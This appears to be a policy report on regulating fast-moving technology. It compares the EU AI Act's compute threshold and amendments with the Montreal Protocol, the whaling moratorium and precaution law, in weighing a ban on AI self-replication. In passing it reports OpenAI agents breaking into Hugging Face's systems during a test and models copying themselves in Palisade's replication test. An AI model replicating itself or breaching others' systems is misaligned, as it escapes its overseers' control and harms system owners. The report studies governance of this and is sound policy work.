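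EUbusiness' *EU final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* describes the reform as a shift towards judging plants by their final genetic make-up instead of how breeders made them. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced will be treated like ordinary crops after a check, while other edited plants will stay under the old law.

The shift is partial, because the new law applies only to plants obtained by targeted mutagenesis or by cisgenesis, which adds genes from a plant that could have crossbred with the crop. A method invented in 2030 that produced the same change might not count as either and so fall under the 2001 rules. Inf'OGM, a French organisation critical of modified crops, points out that legislators did not change the old definition of a modified organism, though its own objection is that the law deregulates the vast majority of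 the new plants.

### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. It imposed hardly any duties for most other systems. An annex defined AI by technique, listing machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical methods.

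The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act had no category for a model without a particular use. GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator, had been available for ten months and could translate, summarise, write code or compare job applications. Under the draft, its developer would have had few duties, while a small firm that built a recruitment tool on it would have had to answer for training data it had never seen.

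GPT-3 already existed when the drafters wrote the law, but they misjudged how important it would become. Waiting for the product to exist did not prevent that mistake, though campaigners and critics both cite the case as an example of law failing to anticipate technology.

Governments had begun to rewrite the text before ChatGPT appeared. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council, introduced general-purpose systems into the draft, mainly to exempt them. France proposed duties for them in 2022. The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That position covered general-purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes and left the details for later. In June 2023 the Parliament wrote separate duties for what it called foundation models. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect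 their own AI companies. Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, and the rules on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025.

The final definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, covers any model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It mentions self-supervision, the training method behind most language models, only as an example, so a model trained differently can still qualify. The legislators also dropped the annex of AI techniques.

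The definition leaves out models that developers use only for research, development or testing before putting them on the market. An unreleased model that broke into another company's systems during a test, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, could therefore fall outside it. This boundary is sensible for the Act, which is meant to regulate products sold in Europe, but it would be a serious gap in a ban on autonomous replication, because a first escape is likely to happen during a laboratory test.

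### Why a count of training operations became a weaker measure

Under the Act, makers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", have extra duties such as testing the models against attack and reporting serious incidents. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. The EU's threshold is about 30 times higher. When negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, the Commission thought it covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

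Measuring the computing power used to train a model has an advantage over testing the model's abilities, because nobody has to agree on what the model can do. A developer reserves its computers months in advance, so it knows before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, explains that the developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks.

But the link between training operations and ability has loosened, because better methods achieve the same results with less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the training computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^25 operations in December 2023 would have needed about an eighth of that two years later, and the presumption would no longer have applied to it.

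Developers also found improvements that add little or nothing to the training total. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. This uses computation each time the model runs, but the Act counts only what a developer spends before release, including any later rounds of training. A good harness also adds ability without adding training operations, as does training a small model on a larger one's answers, although the Act's recitals count the operations spent generating those answers.

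Qwen3.6-27B, which has about 27 billion parameters, matched GPT-5.4 in Palisade's replication test. By the approximation above, Alibaba would have had to train it on about 62 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations. The company reported using 36 trillion for the earlier Qwen3 generation, so the newer model is probably below the threshold unless later stages of training added many more operations. A ban on replication that applied only to models above this threshold would probably not have covered the model that copied itself best.

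Defenders of the threshold can answer that it only decides who has to argue first and was never meant as a definition. A developer whose model exceeds it may argue that the model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of users or the model's access to tools.

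South Korea's rules lack this flexibility. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that Korea set its threshold at 10^26 operations and made it one of three conditions that a model must meet, so an efficient model below the threshold is exempt however capable it is. A model between the European and Korean thresholds is treated as a systemic risk in Europe but falls outside Korea's class, so drafters of a treaty could not simply adopt an existing number.

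### How long each repair took

The Act lets the Commission change the threshold by a delegated act, a rule it writes under powers the legislators have given it. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by three more. Under the text reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission must keep the threshold up to date with "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency".

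Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they make capable models possible with fewer operations, but cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because many more developers can then pass it with models that are no longer exceptional. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the aim as continuing to single out the most advanced models, and mentions additional thresholds as an option. The survey's July 2026 data still lists the threshold as 10^25, nearly two years after o1 appeared.

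The Commission has less power over the list of banned practices. It must consider every year whether the list needs to change, but only Parliament and the Council can change it. Their first chance came with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly to reduce the burden on companies. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments since the Act's adoption.

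The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

Legislators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product such as a machine counts as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the original wording risked extending the classification too far. Legislators corrected the faulty definition before its duties had applied to anyone. This supports critics who say early definitions go wrong, but also the reply that a delay between adoption and application makes errors easy to fix.

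During the negotiations, Parliament and the Council added two bans, one on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one on those that make child sexual abuse material. Users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people around the start of 2026. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the bans apply from 2 December 2026. An app that "undressed" photographs of women had already caused a scandal in June 2019, before the Commission drafted the Act.

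| Problem | When it became apparent | When the repair applies | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak protection for old email | 2004 | Congress passed no repair, despite House votes in 2016 and 2017 | None |
| Gene-edited plants under the 2001 rules | July 2018 | July 2028 | 10 years |
| No rules for general-purpose models | November 2022, at the latest | August 2025 | 32 months |
| No ban on AI-made intimate images | June 2019 | December 2026 | 7½ years |
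| High-risk deadlines too early | November 2025, at the latest | July 2026 | 8 months |
| Training threshold less informative | September 2024 | Unchanged in July 2026 | At least 22 months |

The UN's scientific panel cites two rates at which the length of software tasks that AI can finish doubles. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow about 24-fold in the 32 months between ChatGPT's release and the date the rules for general-purpose models began to apply. The only legal fix that took less than a year mostly postponed obligations. Delays are the easiest amendments to agree on because companies want them and governments need the time to prepare.

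### Rules on use and rules on capability

The AI Act began as a law about uses of AI, and its final version added a chapter on what models can do. Most other governments have kept to regulating uses. In the survey of the EU and 19 countries without a leading AI developer, 90 of the 127 prohibitions that concern general-purpose AI target a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. Ten of the 24 bans on capabilities come from the United Arab Emirates, mostly from non-binding documents.

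None of the 127 specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect. The rules on loss of control, which come closest to the replication debate, also differ widely. Emirati ethics documents state that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. An assessment framework in the Australian state of New South Wales calls for limits on self-replication and a working off switch. Indian guidelines recommend human approval for critical actions, and the EU's code of practice commits its signatories not to proceed in some circumstances. Diplomats would not find a common definition in national law.

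This seems to strongly support the view that nobody can yet define a dangerous capability, and the survey is more credible because a member of The Future Society, one of the Global Call's founding organisations, supervised it. But some of the pattern has other explanations. The sample leaves out military rules, as well as the United States and China, where companies build nearly all the leading models. A country with no such company has little opportunity to regulate what models can do. Legislators also often banned a use by extending an existing law, such as a criminal statute on sexual images, but had no such law to extend to models that copy themselves.

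A rule on use goes out of date slowly because it describes human conduct, which changes more slowly than software. Its drawback is that officials can punish misuse only after it happens, whereas they can test a capability before release. That delay is acceptable for fraud but much less so for irreversible harm. The survey found a single prohibition on helping people to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

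The Omnibus bans on intimate images take a middle course by placing a duty on developers before any victim exists while keeping the technical ability to generate images legal. A recital states that the bans should not prevent developers from building that ability. A developer breaks the rule by marketing a system intended for the banned material, or by marketing, without adequate safeguards, one for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Users break it only if they intend to make the material.

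A replication ban with the same structure would forbid releasing an agent that foreseeably installs itself on other people's computers, unless the developer had taken adequate precautions. It would still allow models that are good at installing software, which the Global Call's example wording does not clearly do. The Omnibus also exempts tests of whether a system complies with the ban on child abuse material, and a similar exemption would protect experiments such as Palisade's.

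The rule's weakness is that it depends on the words "foreseeable" and "adequate". For intimate images, officials could look at years of abuse and at filters that other companies already used, but for replication, developers would have little experience to show which safeguards work. The rule also would not cover a model that escaped before release.

### Wording, numbers and the power to amend

Definitions that describe a result have lasted better than those that name a technique. The 1986 statute's broad definition of an electronic communication still applied after webmail arrived, and the chemical and biological weapons treaties, which define what they ban by purpose, cover poisons invented since. The 2001 directive's exemption for mutagenesis depended on the method, so a court had to decide whether it covered gene editing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model is too recent to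 be strong evidence, although it already covers models that reason at length before answering, which did not exist when negotiators agreed on it.

A broad description makes it hard for a company to tell whether its model shows "significant generality", so the Commission put a number in its guidelines. A draft of April 2025 suggested treating a model as general-purpose above 10^22 training operations, and the final version in July raised the threshold tenfold. The Commission could make the change in three months because guidelines need no vote.

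Outdated numbers can also stay in law for different reasons, depending on who can change them. Congress put the 180 days into a statute, and a unanimous vote in one chamber was not enough to remove it. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold almost alone, but had not done so two years after the Act took effect. A simple procedure removes one obstacle, but officials still have to decide that the old number is wrong and, in this case, whether to raise or lower it.

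An international ban would have no body like the European Commission to update it. States could let a technical body set the replication threshold, as Segerie proposes, but that body could then loosen the ban as well as tighten it, and companies would lobby it to do both. The AI Act's annual review of banned practices has a related flaw, since the Commission must consider changes but nobody has to vote on them.

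## The Montreal Protocol and the whaling moratorium: two rules with scheduled review

Supporters of early bans often promise that a scheduled review will correct any mistake. Governments made that promise twice in the 1980s. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that scientists suspected of destroying the ozone layer, and its parties have revised it repeatedly since. The whaling moratorium of 1982 cut commercial catch limits to zero, with a scientific assessment due by 1990, and the limits are still zero today.

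### What negotiators knew about ozone in 1987

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators from the 1930s, and later in spray cans, foam and electronics. These gases are cheap and non-toxic, and they do not burn. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them up and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that absorbs most of the sun's cancer-causing ultraviolet rays.

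Thirteen years later nobody had shown that this was happening worldwide. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes. Computer models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. British scientists had reported in 1985 that early-spring ozone over Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s, but most scientists considered this an anomaly because it did not fit the models.

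Benedick had reason to stress the uncertainty, because greater uncertainty makes the treaty look more impressive. Scientists had already found CFCs and reactive chlorine in the stratosphere, so there was more evidence for the mechanism than for the damage. Similarly, experiments have demonstrated several of the steps in AI replication, but nobody has observed the harm.

The negotiators chose a modest first step. The original text, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covers five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Industrial countries had to freeze their consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. They only had to freeze their consumption of halons, from 1992. Developing countries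 that used little of either had ten more years to comply, and some countries could finish CFC factories they were already building.

The protocol's cuts were too small. In March 1988, six months after the signing, an international panel reported that ozone over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere had fallen between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs and halons were responsible. The models behind the treaty had underestimated the loss. Over Antarctica, chlorine had risen for decades without visible effect, but once it passed about two parts per billion, the ozone collapsed. Scientists now calculated that even if chlorine stopped rising, the Antarctic loss would be permanent.

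The treaty's critics were therefore right that nobody understood the problem well enough to write a correct rule. But waiting for proof would have delayed the first rule without making the second easier to write.

### How the parties change the limits

The 1987 text set out a procedure for revising the limits:

1. Starting in 1990, and at least every four years after that, the parties assess the limits using the latest scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene panels of experts at least a year beforehand, and the panels have a year to report.
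2. Anyone who wants to change a limit must have a proposal ready early enough for the treaty's secretariat to send it to all parties six months before the meeting that will decide.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change, which the treaty calls an adjustment.
4. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and nobody has to ratify it. It normally takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies governments.

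Under the 1987 rules, the two-thirds majority needed to adopt an adjustment also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. This protected the United States and Europe, which used the most. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem", and the rule gave countries like his little influence. A 1990 amendment replaced the consumption test with a requirement for majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The parties have so far adopted every adjustment by consensus, though the possibility of a vote probably discourages a single government from holding out.

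For industrial countries, the first round of adjustments turned the 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out, and the second brought the end date forward by four years.

| Meeting | CFCs | Halons |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve by 1998 | Freeze in 1992 |
| London, 1990 | End by 2000 | End by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End by 1996 | End by 1994 |

The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) shows that the changes agreed at the London meeting took effect on 7 March 1991, just over eight months later. Developing countries had until 2010 to end CFC production and consumption.

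Adjustments can only change the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. To add a new chemical, the parties must amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only states that ratify it. The London amendment, which added carbon tetrachloride and other chemicals, took about two years to come into force. Governments can refuse a rule on a new industry, but under the revised text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the parties restrict trade in a chemical with states that have not accepted the limits on it.

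A later amendment dealt with a problem that the phase-out had helped to create. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties agreed to cut HFCs by 80% to 85% over the following three decades. The amendment came into force in January 2019. The parties could hardly have written this rule in 1987, when few HFCs were in use.

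The treaty's ability to relax a limit that proved too strict has been tested much less. Its 1987 text let the parties cancel the final cut to 50%, but only by a two-thirds majority representing two-thirds of consumption, a higher bar than for tightening. They never had reason to do so. They have allowed narrow exceptions, such as CFCs for asthma inhalers, and the revised text lets developing countries use small amounts of a less harmful substitute in the 2030s to treat burns and make rocket engines. These exceptions show that review can spare a valuable use, but not that governments would abandon a ban if the science behind it proved wrong.

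CFCs also show that an entrenched technology can be banned. Industry had relied on them for half a century, and Benedick estimates that billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of jobs were at stake. But a firm could replace one coolant with another and keep selling refrigerators. American producers and users accepted international controls in 1986, before formal negotiations began, and substitutes arrived sooner and cost less than experts had predicted. An AI developer that had to give up a model's skill at installing software would have no such substitute.

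### A temporary ban on whaling

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty. It sets catch limits in a document called the Schedule, which members can change only with three-quarters of the votes cast for or against. By the 1970s the commission had let whalers drastically reduce many whale populations, and its scientists lacked the data to say how many whales whalers could safely kill.

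In 1982 the members of the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Under the clause, reproduced in California Coastal Commission (2010), the provision "will be kept under review, based upon the best scientific advice", and the whaling commission would assess the decision's effects and consider other limits by 1990 at the latest. The whaling commission's history, *The 'moratorium'*, attributes the vote partly to scientific uncertainty and partly to disagreement about whether whaling was acceptable at all, though the clause mentioned only the science.

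The IWC's Scientific Committee missed the deadline but produced a method, the Revised Management Procedure, after more than eight years of work. The procedure calculates a catch limit from past catches and estimates of current numbers, and it allows no hunting of any population below 54% of its original size. The committee tested it in computer simulations, deliberately using bad data to see whether the simulated whale populations would survive. The commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but did not use it.

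By then most members wanted an inspection scheme in place before the moratorium ended. At the 1992 meeting in Glasgow, 16 countries voted to develop one, 11 abstained, and only Norway, which wanted to end the moratorium at once, voted against (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Negotiators then spent twelve years arguing about observers on ships, satellite tracking, DNA records of whale meat, animal welfare and who would pay. In 2004 the chairman proposed a compromise that would have ended the moratorium on a fixed date and confined commercial whaling to national waters at first, perhaps for five years. Some governments objected to linking the inspection scheme to the end of the moratorium, although the scheme was meant to allow whaling to resume. The talks reached an impasse in 2006.

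The International Whaling Commission never had to vote to keep the moratorium. *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* (1998) records that when the commission's 1998 meeting made no change, staff moved the zero catch limits forward to the next season. Japan repeatedly asked for an interim quota of 50 minke whales for its coastal towns, and members refused each time.

The three-quarters rule was not the only obstacle to lifting the moratorium. In 2005 Japan proposed an inspection scheme that would also have lifted it, and the proposal lost by 23 votes to 29, so it would have failed even under a simple-majority rule. The following year the whaling countries and their allies won a declaration, by 33 votes to 32, that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect, because a change to the Schedule would have needed 49 of those 65 votes.

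### How whaling countries got round the ban

The 1946 treaty lets a government escape a new limit by objecting to it within a fixed period. Under a note in the Schedule, reproduced in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1995), the zero limits do not bind certain governments. WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026) is therefore wrong to say that every whaling nation agreed to the ban. One of the exempt governments, Norway, resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the IWC, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium, and resumed in 2006.

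Japan also objected in 1982 but withdrew its objection under American pressure. It continued to kill whales under a clause that allows hunting for research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme did not qualify. In September 2018 Japan proposed a committee on sustainable whaling and an easier way to change catch limits. Members rejected the plan by 41 votes to 27. Japan left the IWC on 30 June 2019 and began commercial whaling the next day.

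When Japan left the IWC, it stopped hunting in the Antarctic and now hunts only in its own waters, where it authorised a catch of up to 412 whales in 2026, according to WAMC. But it now sets that limit itself, without an IWC vote.

The commission remains divided. At its meeting in Hobart, Australia, in autumn 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. Alberts (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reports that the resolution was no longer under consideration by the last day. The three-quarters majority that protects the moratorium also makes it hard for its supporters to add to it. At the same meeting, they fell four votes short of creating a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*.

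### Whether the commission broke its promise

The governments that kept the moratorium can point out that the clause promised only an assessment and a discussion of other limits. They also had good reason to insist on inspection. In late 1993 Russian scientists began to reveal that Soviet fleets had secretly killed far more whales than they reported, well over 100,000 in total. A method that calculates safe limits from past catches depends on accurate catch records, and its designers could not have known in the 1980s how false some of them were. The loss to consumers has been small and has shrunk. WAMC puts Japanese consumption of whale meat at about 200,000 tons a year in the 1960s and roughly 5,000 tons now.

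The whaling countries have a strong complaint about the reasons for keeping the moratorium. The 1946 treaty aimed to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way, and the 1982 clause tied the review to science. The Scientific Committee unanimously recommended its method, and its British chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in 1993 after the commission would not adopt it. Since then many members have opposed whaling regardless of how many whales there are. In October 2026 the British government called commercial whaling "unnecessarily cruel" in Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*. That is a serious moral position, but it does not depend on whale numbers.

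The International Whaling Commission arguably did what it had literally promised, except that it missed the deadline. But the whaling countries had reasonably understood that better science could bring back some hunting, and the commission did not honor that understanding. It was legitimate to require an inspection scheme, but not to refuse to let a completed scheme end the ban. States that watched this happen have a reason to distrust any "temporary" AI ban that is supposed to change with the evidence.

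### Design choices for a review

Both agreements provided for review, so having one was not enough. They differed on these points:

| Choice | Montreal Protocol | Whaling moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the evidence | Expert panels report, then the parties decide | The Scientific Committee advises, then the commission decides |
| If members cannot agree | Existing limits and scheduled cuts continue | Zero limits continue |
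| Majority for a change | Two-thirds, including most developing and most other countries | Three-quarters |
| Members that disagree | Bound by adjustments | May object and escape the limit |
| Interval | Assessment at least every four years | One assessment, due by 1990 |

Neither treaty gave scientists the final decision, and it would be hard to persuade governments to do so. As a compromise, an AI ban based on uncertainty could name the scientific findings that would justify lifting it, for instance that developers can reliably shut down every copy of a replicating system. This would make it harder for states to add conditions later, though they would need some way to respond to a discovery like the Soviet fraud. If their objection is moral, as with letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, they should say so and not promise that better evidence will end the ban.

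The default outcome when a rule comes up for review determines which side needs a majority. In both agreements, the existing rule stays in force if the parties cannot agree to change it, whereas a sunset clause, like the one in the 1899 balloon declaration, makes the rule lapse. Had the whaling moratorium lapsed in 1990, its supporters would have needed a three-quarters majority to renew it, four years before the commission accepted a safe method of setting catches. When the harm is irreversible, continuing the ban is the safer default. The drawback is that a mistaken ban also continues, and a ban that starts by allowing nothing can be mistaken only by being too strict.

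Requiring a large majority to change a rule makes its mistakes harder to correct. The ozone treaty's limits started mild, so they were more likely to be too weak than too strict, and governments could tighten them by a vote that was easier to win than a vote to cancel the cuts. An AI ban that starts out strict is more likely to err in the other direction. Its drafters could require a large majority to repeal it but a smaller one to exempt a specific activity, such as a controlled replication test, once a technical panel had found it safe.

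Binding the members that disagree also has advantages, because otherwise the states most likely to break a rule can exempt themselves. Norway, a major whaling country, is exempt from the moratorium because it objected, but it still votes on the rules for everyone else. However, a government bound against its will may leave, as Japan did after withdrawing its objection. The ozone treaty reduces that risk by restricting trade with non-members and, since 1990, through a fund that helps poorer members pay for substitutes.

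### Review intervals and the pace of AI

Assessments every four years are frequent enough for the ozone layer, which changes slowly because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. The IWC has met only every two years since 2012, but this matters little because whale populations rarely grow by more than about 10% a year.

AI changes much faster. The table shows how much the length of software tasks AI can finish would grow over some of the intervals in these two agreements, if the doubling times that the UN's scientific panel cites continued to hold.

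| Interval | Length | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of the London adjustments until they took effect | 8 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| Between IWC meetings | 24 months | 11 times | 64 times |
| Ozone panel's report of March 1988 until the London adjustments took effect | 36 months | 35 times | 512 times |
| Longest gap between ozone assessments | 48 months | 116 times | 4,096 times |

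The larger figures are arithmetic, not forecasts, and task length measures only one kind of ability. But Palisade's replication test supports a similar concern, because Anthropic's results on it changed greatly within nine months. An ozone adjustment takes at least a year from proposal to effect, because the notice and waiting periods are six months each, and changes to the chemical weapons schedules take about as long. A review body with the same timetable could have started work on a threshold before the change in Anthropic's results and finished after it.

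Drafters could shorten both periods. They could also let members call a meeting early. The ozone treaty allows this if a third of its parties support the request within six months, although six months is a long time for AI.

But frequent changes would weaken the certainty that helped the ozone treaty succeed. Benedick argues that companies invested in substitutes because the treaty made it certain that the market for CFCs would shrink. A developer that expected a new capability limit every few months could not plan training runs around the limits, and might spend its money on lobbying the review body instead. It would help to keep the ban and the conditions for lifting it fixed for years, and let a technical panel update the tests and the pass mark two or three times a year, within bounds that governments had agreed in advance.

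## Precaution in international law: from modified crops to AI

Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, before anyone had measured a worldwide loss of ozone. Five years later, at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, more than 170 governments adopted a general statement of the reasoning behind such early action, which lawyers call the precautionary approach or precautionary principle. Some supporters of AI bans claim that international law allows states to ban a technology before anyone has proved it harmful, and others claim that it requires them to. Courts have given the first claim considerable support and the second much less.

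### What Principle 15 says

Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation" where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage".

The damage must be serious or irreversible, but need not be both. If an AI system had copied itself too widely to be recalled, the damage might qualify as irreversible even if each copy did little harm. The word "threats" is harder to apply. Almost any harm can be imagined, so courts have had to decide how much evidence a government needs before it can treat one as a threat.

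Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a law review article about AI, point out that a "cost-effective" measure need not pass a cost-benefit test. Its protection doesn't have to be worth the cost, as long as no cheaper measure would protect people equally well. A ban on every model that can install software could fail even this milder test if a rule against agents that install themselves on other people's computers worked as well.

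The clause on uncertainty removes one excuse for delay, but a government can still decline to act because it considers the damage minor or the measure too expensive. The declaration is also not a treaty, and Principle 15 concerns the environment.

Under the weak version of the principle, a government may regulate an activity before proof of harm is complete. Under the strong version, uncertainty is itself a reason to forbid an activity, and whoever wants to go ahead must first prove that it is safe. The UN General Assembly adopted strong wording in its 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which activities "should not proceed" if nobody fully understands their possible harmful effects. The Beijing signatories wanted something similar, with developers showing convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines. Taken literally, the strong version would stop almost everything, because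 nobody can prove that a new activity will never do harm.

### Beef hormones and modified crops

From 1989 the European Community refused to import beef from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones, which it feared might cause cancer. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health requires governments to base such measures on a risk assessment. The Community replied that precaution had become a general rule of international law and supported the ban.

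The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the European ban on hormone-treated beef in 1998. It declined to decide whether the precautionary principle was part of customary law, which binds states even if they have signed no treaty on the subject. It said that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation", and that in any case precaution did not release a government from the WTO agreement's requirements. The European studies linked the hormones to cancer in general but had not examined residues in meat. One expert estimated that eating treated beef might give breast cancer to one woman in a million, but the judges gave this little weight because he had not studied that specific risk.

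In the same ruling, the judges also helped cautious governments by accepting that they may act in good faith on a minority opinion from "qualified and respected sources". A government still needs some relevant science, but in a 2001 asbestos case the judges repeated that it need not follow the scientific majority.

Europe kept its ban, and the United States and Canada retaliated with tariffs on European goods. In 2003 Europe relabelled the ban on five of the six hormones as provisional, but it had still not lifted that ban more than two decades later.

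The dispute over modified crops began in June 1999, when five European governments declared that they would block new approvals until the Community had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The Community approved no new crops until 2004. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that it had unduly delayed its approval procedures. The panel also found against six countries that had banned crops the Community had already approved. European scientific committees had assessed those crops and found no reason for a ban, so the six could not claim that the evidence was insufficient. The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe. Nor did it decide whether precaution was customary law, noting that the legal debate was "still ongoing".

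Article 5.7 of the same WTO agreement allows governments to restrict a product before the evidence is complete. The restriction must be provisional, and the government must look for the missing evidence and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time". In 1999 the Appellate Body ruled that Japan had breached the article by failing to review a rule on imported fruit in almost four years. In 2003, in a case about apples, it added that evidence is insufficient only when there is too little for a proper risk assessment. Article 5.7 therefore does not apply when scientists have studied a subject thoroughly but remain uncertain.

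The agreement does not cover software, but its conditions are a useful test of a ban on autonomous replication.

| Condition in Article 5.7 | How a ban on AI replication compares |
|---|---|
| There is too little evidence for a risk assessment | Probably true of spread across the internet, which nobody has tested, but less true of copying to a prepared machine, which several teams have measured |
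| The government uses the evidence available | Yes, if it relies on work such as RepliBench and the Palisade test |
| It looks for the missing evidence | Only if the ban exempts controlled experiments |
| It reviews the measure within a reasonable period | Four years was too long for fruit and would be far too long for AI |

A government that banned foreign AI services would instead have to comply with the WTO's agreement on services, which has its own exception for measures needed to protect human life or health. The government's case would be stronger if it applied the same ban to its own companies.

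### A river, the seabed and the climate

Argentina tried to use the strong version of the precautionary principle against Uruguay, which had authorised pulp mills on the river between them. It wanted Uruguay to prove that the mills would do no harm. In 2010 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that a precautionary approach "may be relevant" to interpreting the two countries' river treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. One mill had been running since 2007, and Argentina could not show from the monitoring data that it had polluted the river. The court did find that Uruguay should have notified Argentina properly, and it held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when a project may seriously harm a shared resource.

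In 2011 a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion on deep-seabed mining, which no company was yet doing commercially. The Pacific island of Nauru wanted to sponsor a company that was looking for metals there, and had asked what liability a sponsoring state would face. The chamber held that sponsoring states must apply the precautionary approach as part of due diligence, the duty to take reasonable care that people under a state's control do not cause harm. The duty begins when there are "plausible indications of potential risks", and a state that ignores those indications breaches the duty.

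This opinion is the most useful precedent for applying precaution to AI, because it sets a low threshold of evidence for a technology that hardly anyone had used. Its reach is limited, however, because the mining regulations already made the Rio wording binding on the states concerned, and the chamber saw only a "trend" towards a customary rule. The chamber also told sponsoring states to supervise mining companies, but did not tell them to forbid mining.

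The two climate opinions extended this reasoning. In May 2024 the same tribunal advised that states must cut marine pollution from greenhouse gases without waiting for scientific certainty. The ICJ followed in July 2025, in an opinion that the General Assembly had requested. According to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, the ICJ judged risk by both the probability of harm and its severity, and adopted the seabed chamber's phrase about plausible indications. Under that approach a grave harm can require action even when its probability is modest. The court also said that states must actively seek the scientific information they need to assess a risk. Both courts held, according to a Columbia Law School blog post, that due diligence has an objective standard, so a government cannot decide for itself how much care is enough.

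Neither opinion is binding, and the judges had decades of climate research to draw on, so they relied little on precaution. The closest a court has come to a precautionary ban is probably a temporary order from 1999, when the law of the sea tribunal told Japan, Australia and New Zealand not to run experimental tuna fishing beyond their national quotas. Scientists disagreed about the state of the stock, and the tribunal called for "prudence and caution". The order lasted about a year, until an arbitration panel found that it had no power to hear the case.

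### Sterile seeds and solar geoengineering

Diplomats have been more willing than judges to endorse precaution. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every state has joined but the United States has not, have twice asked governments to hold back a technology that hardly anyone was using.

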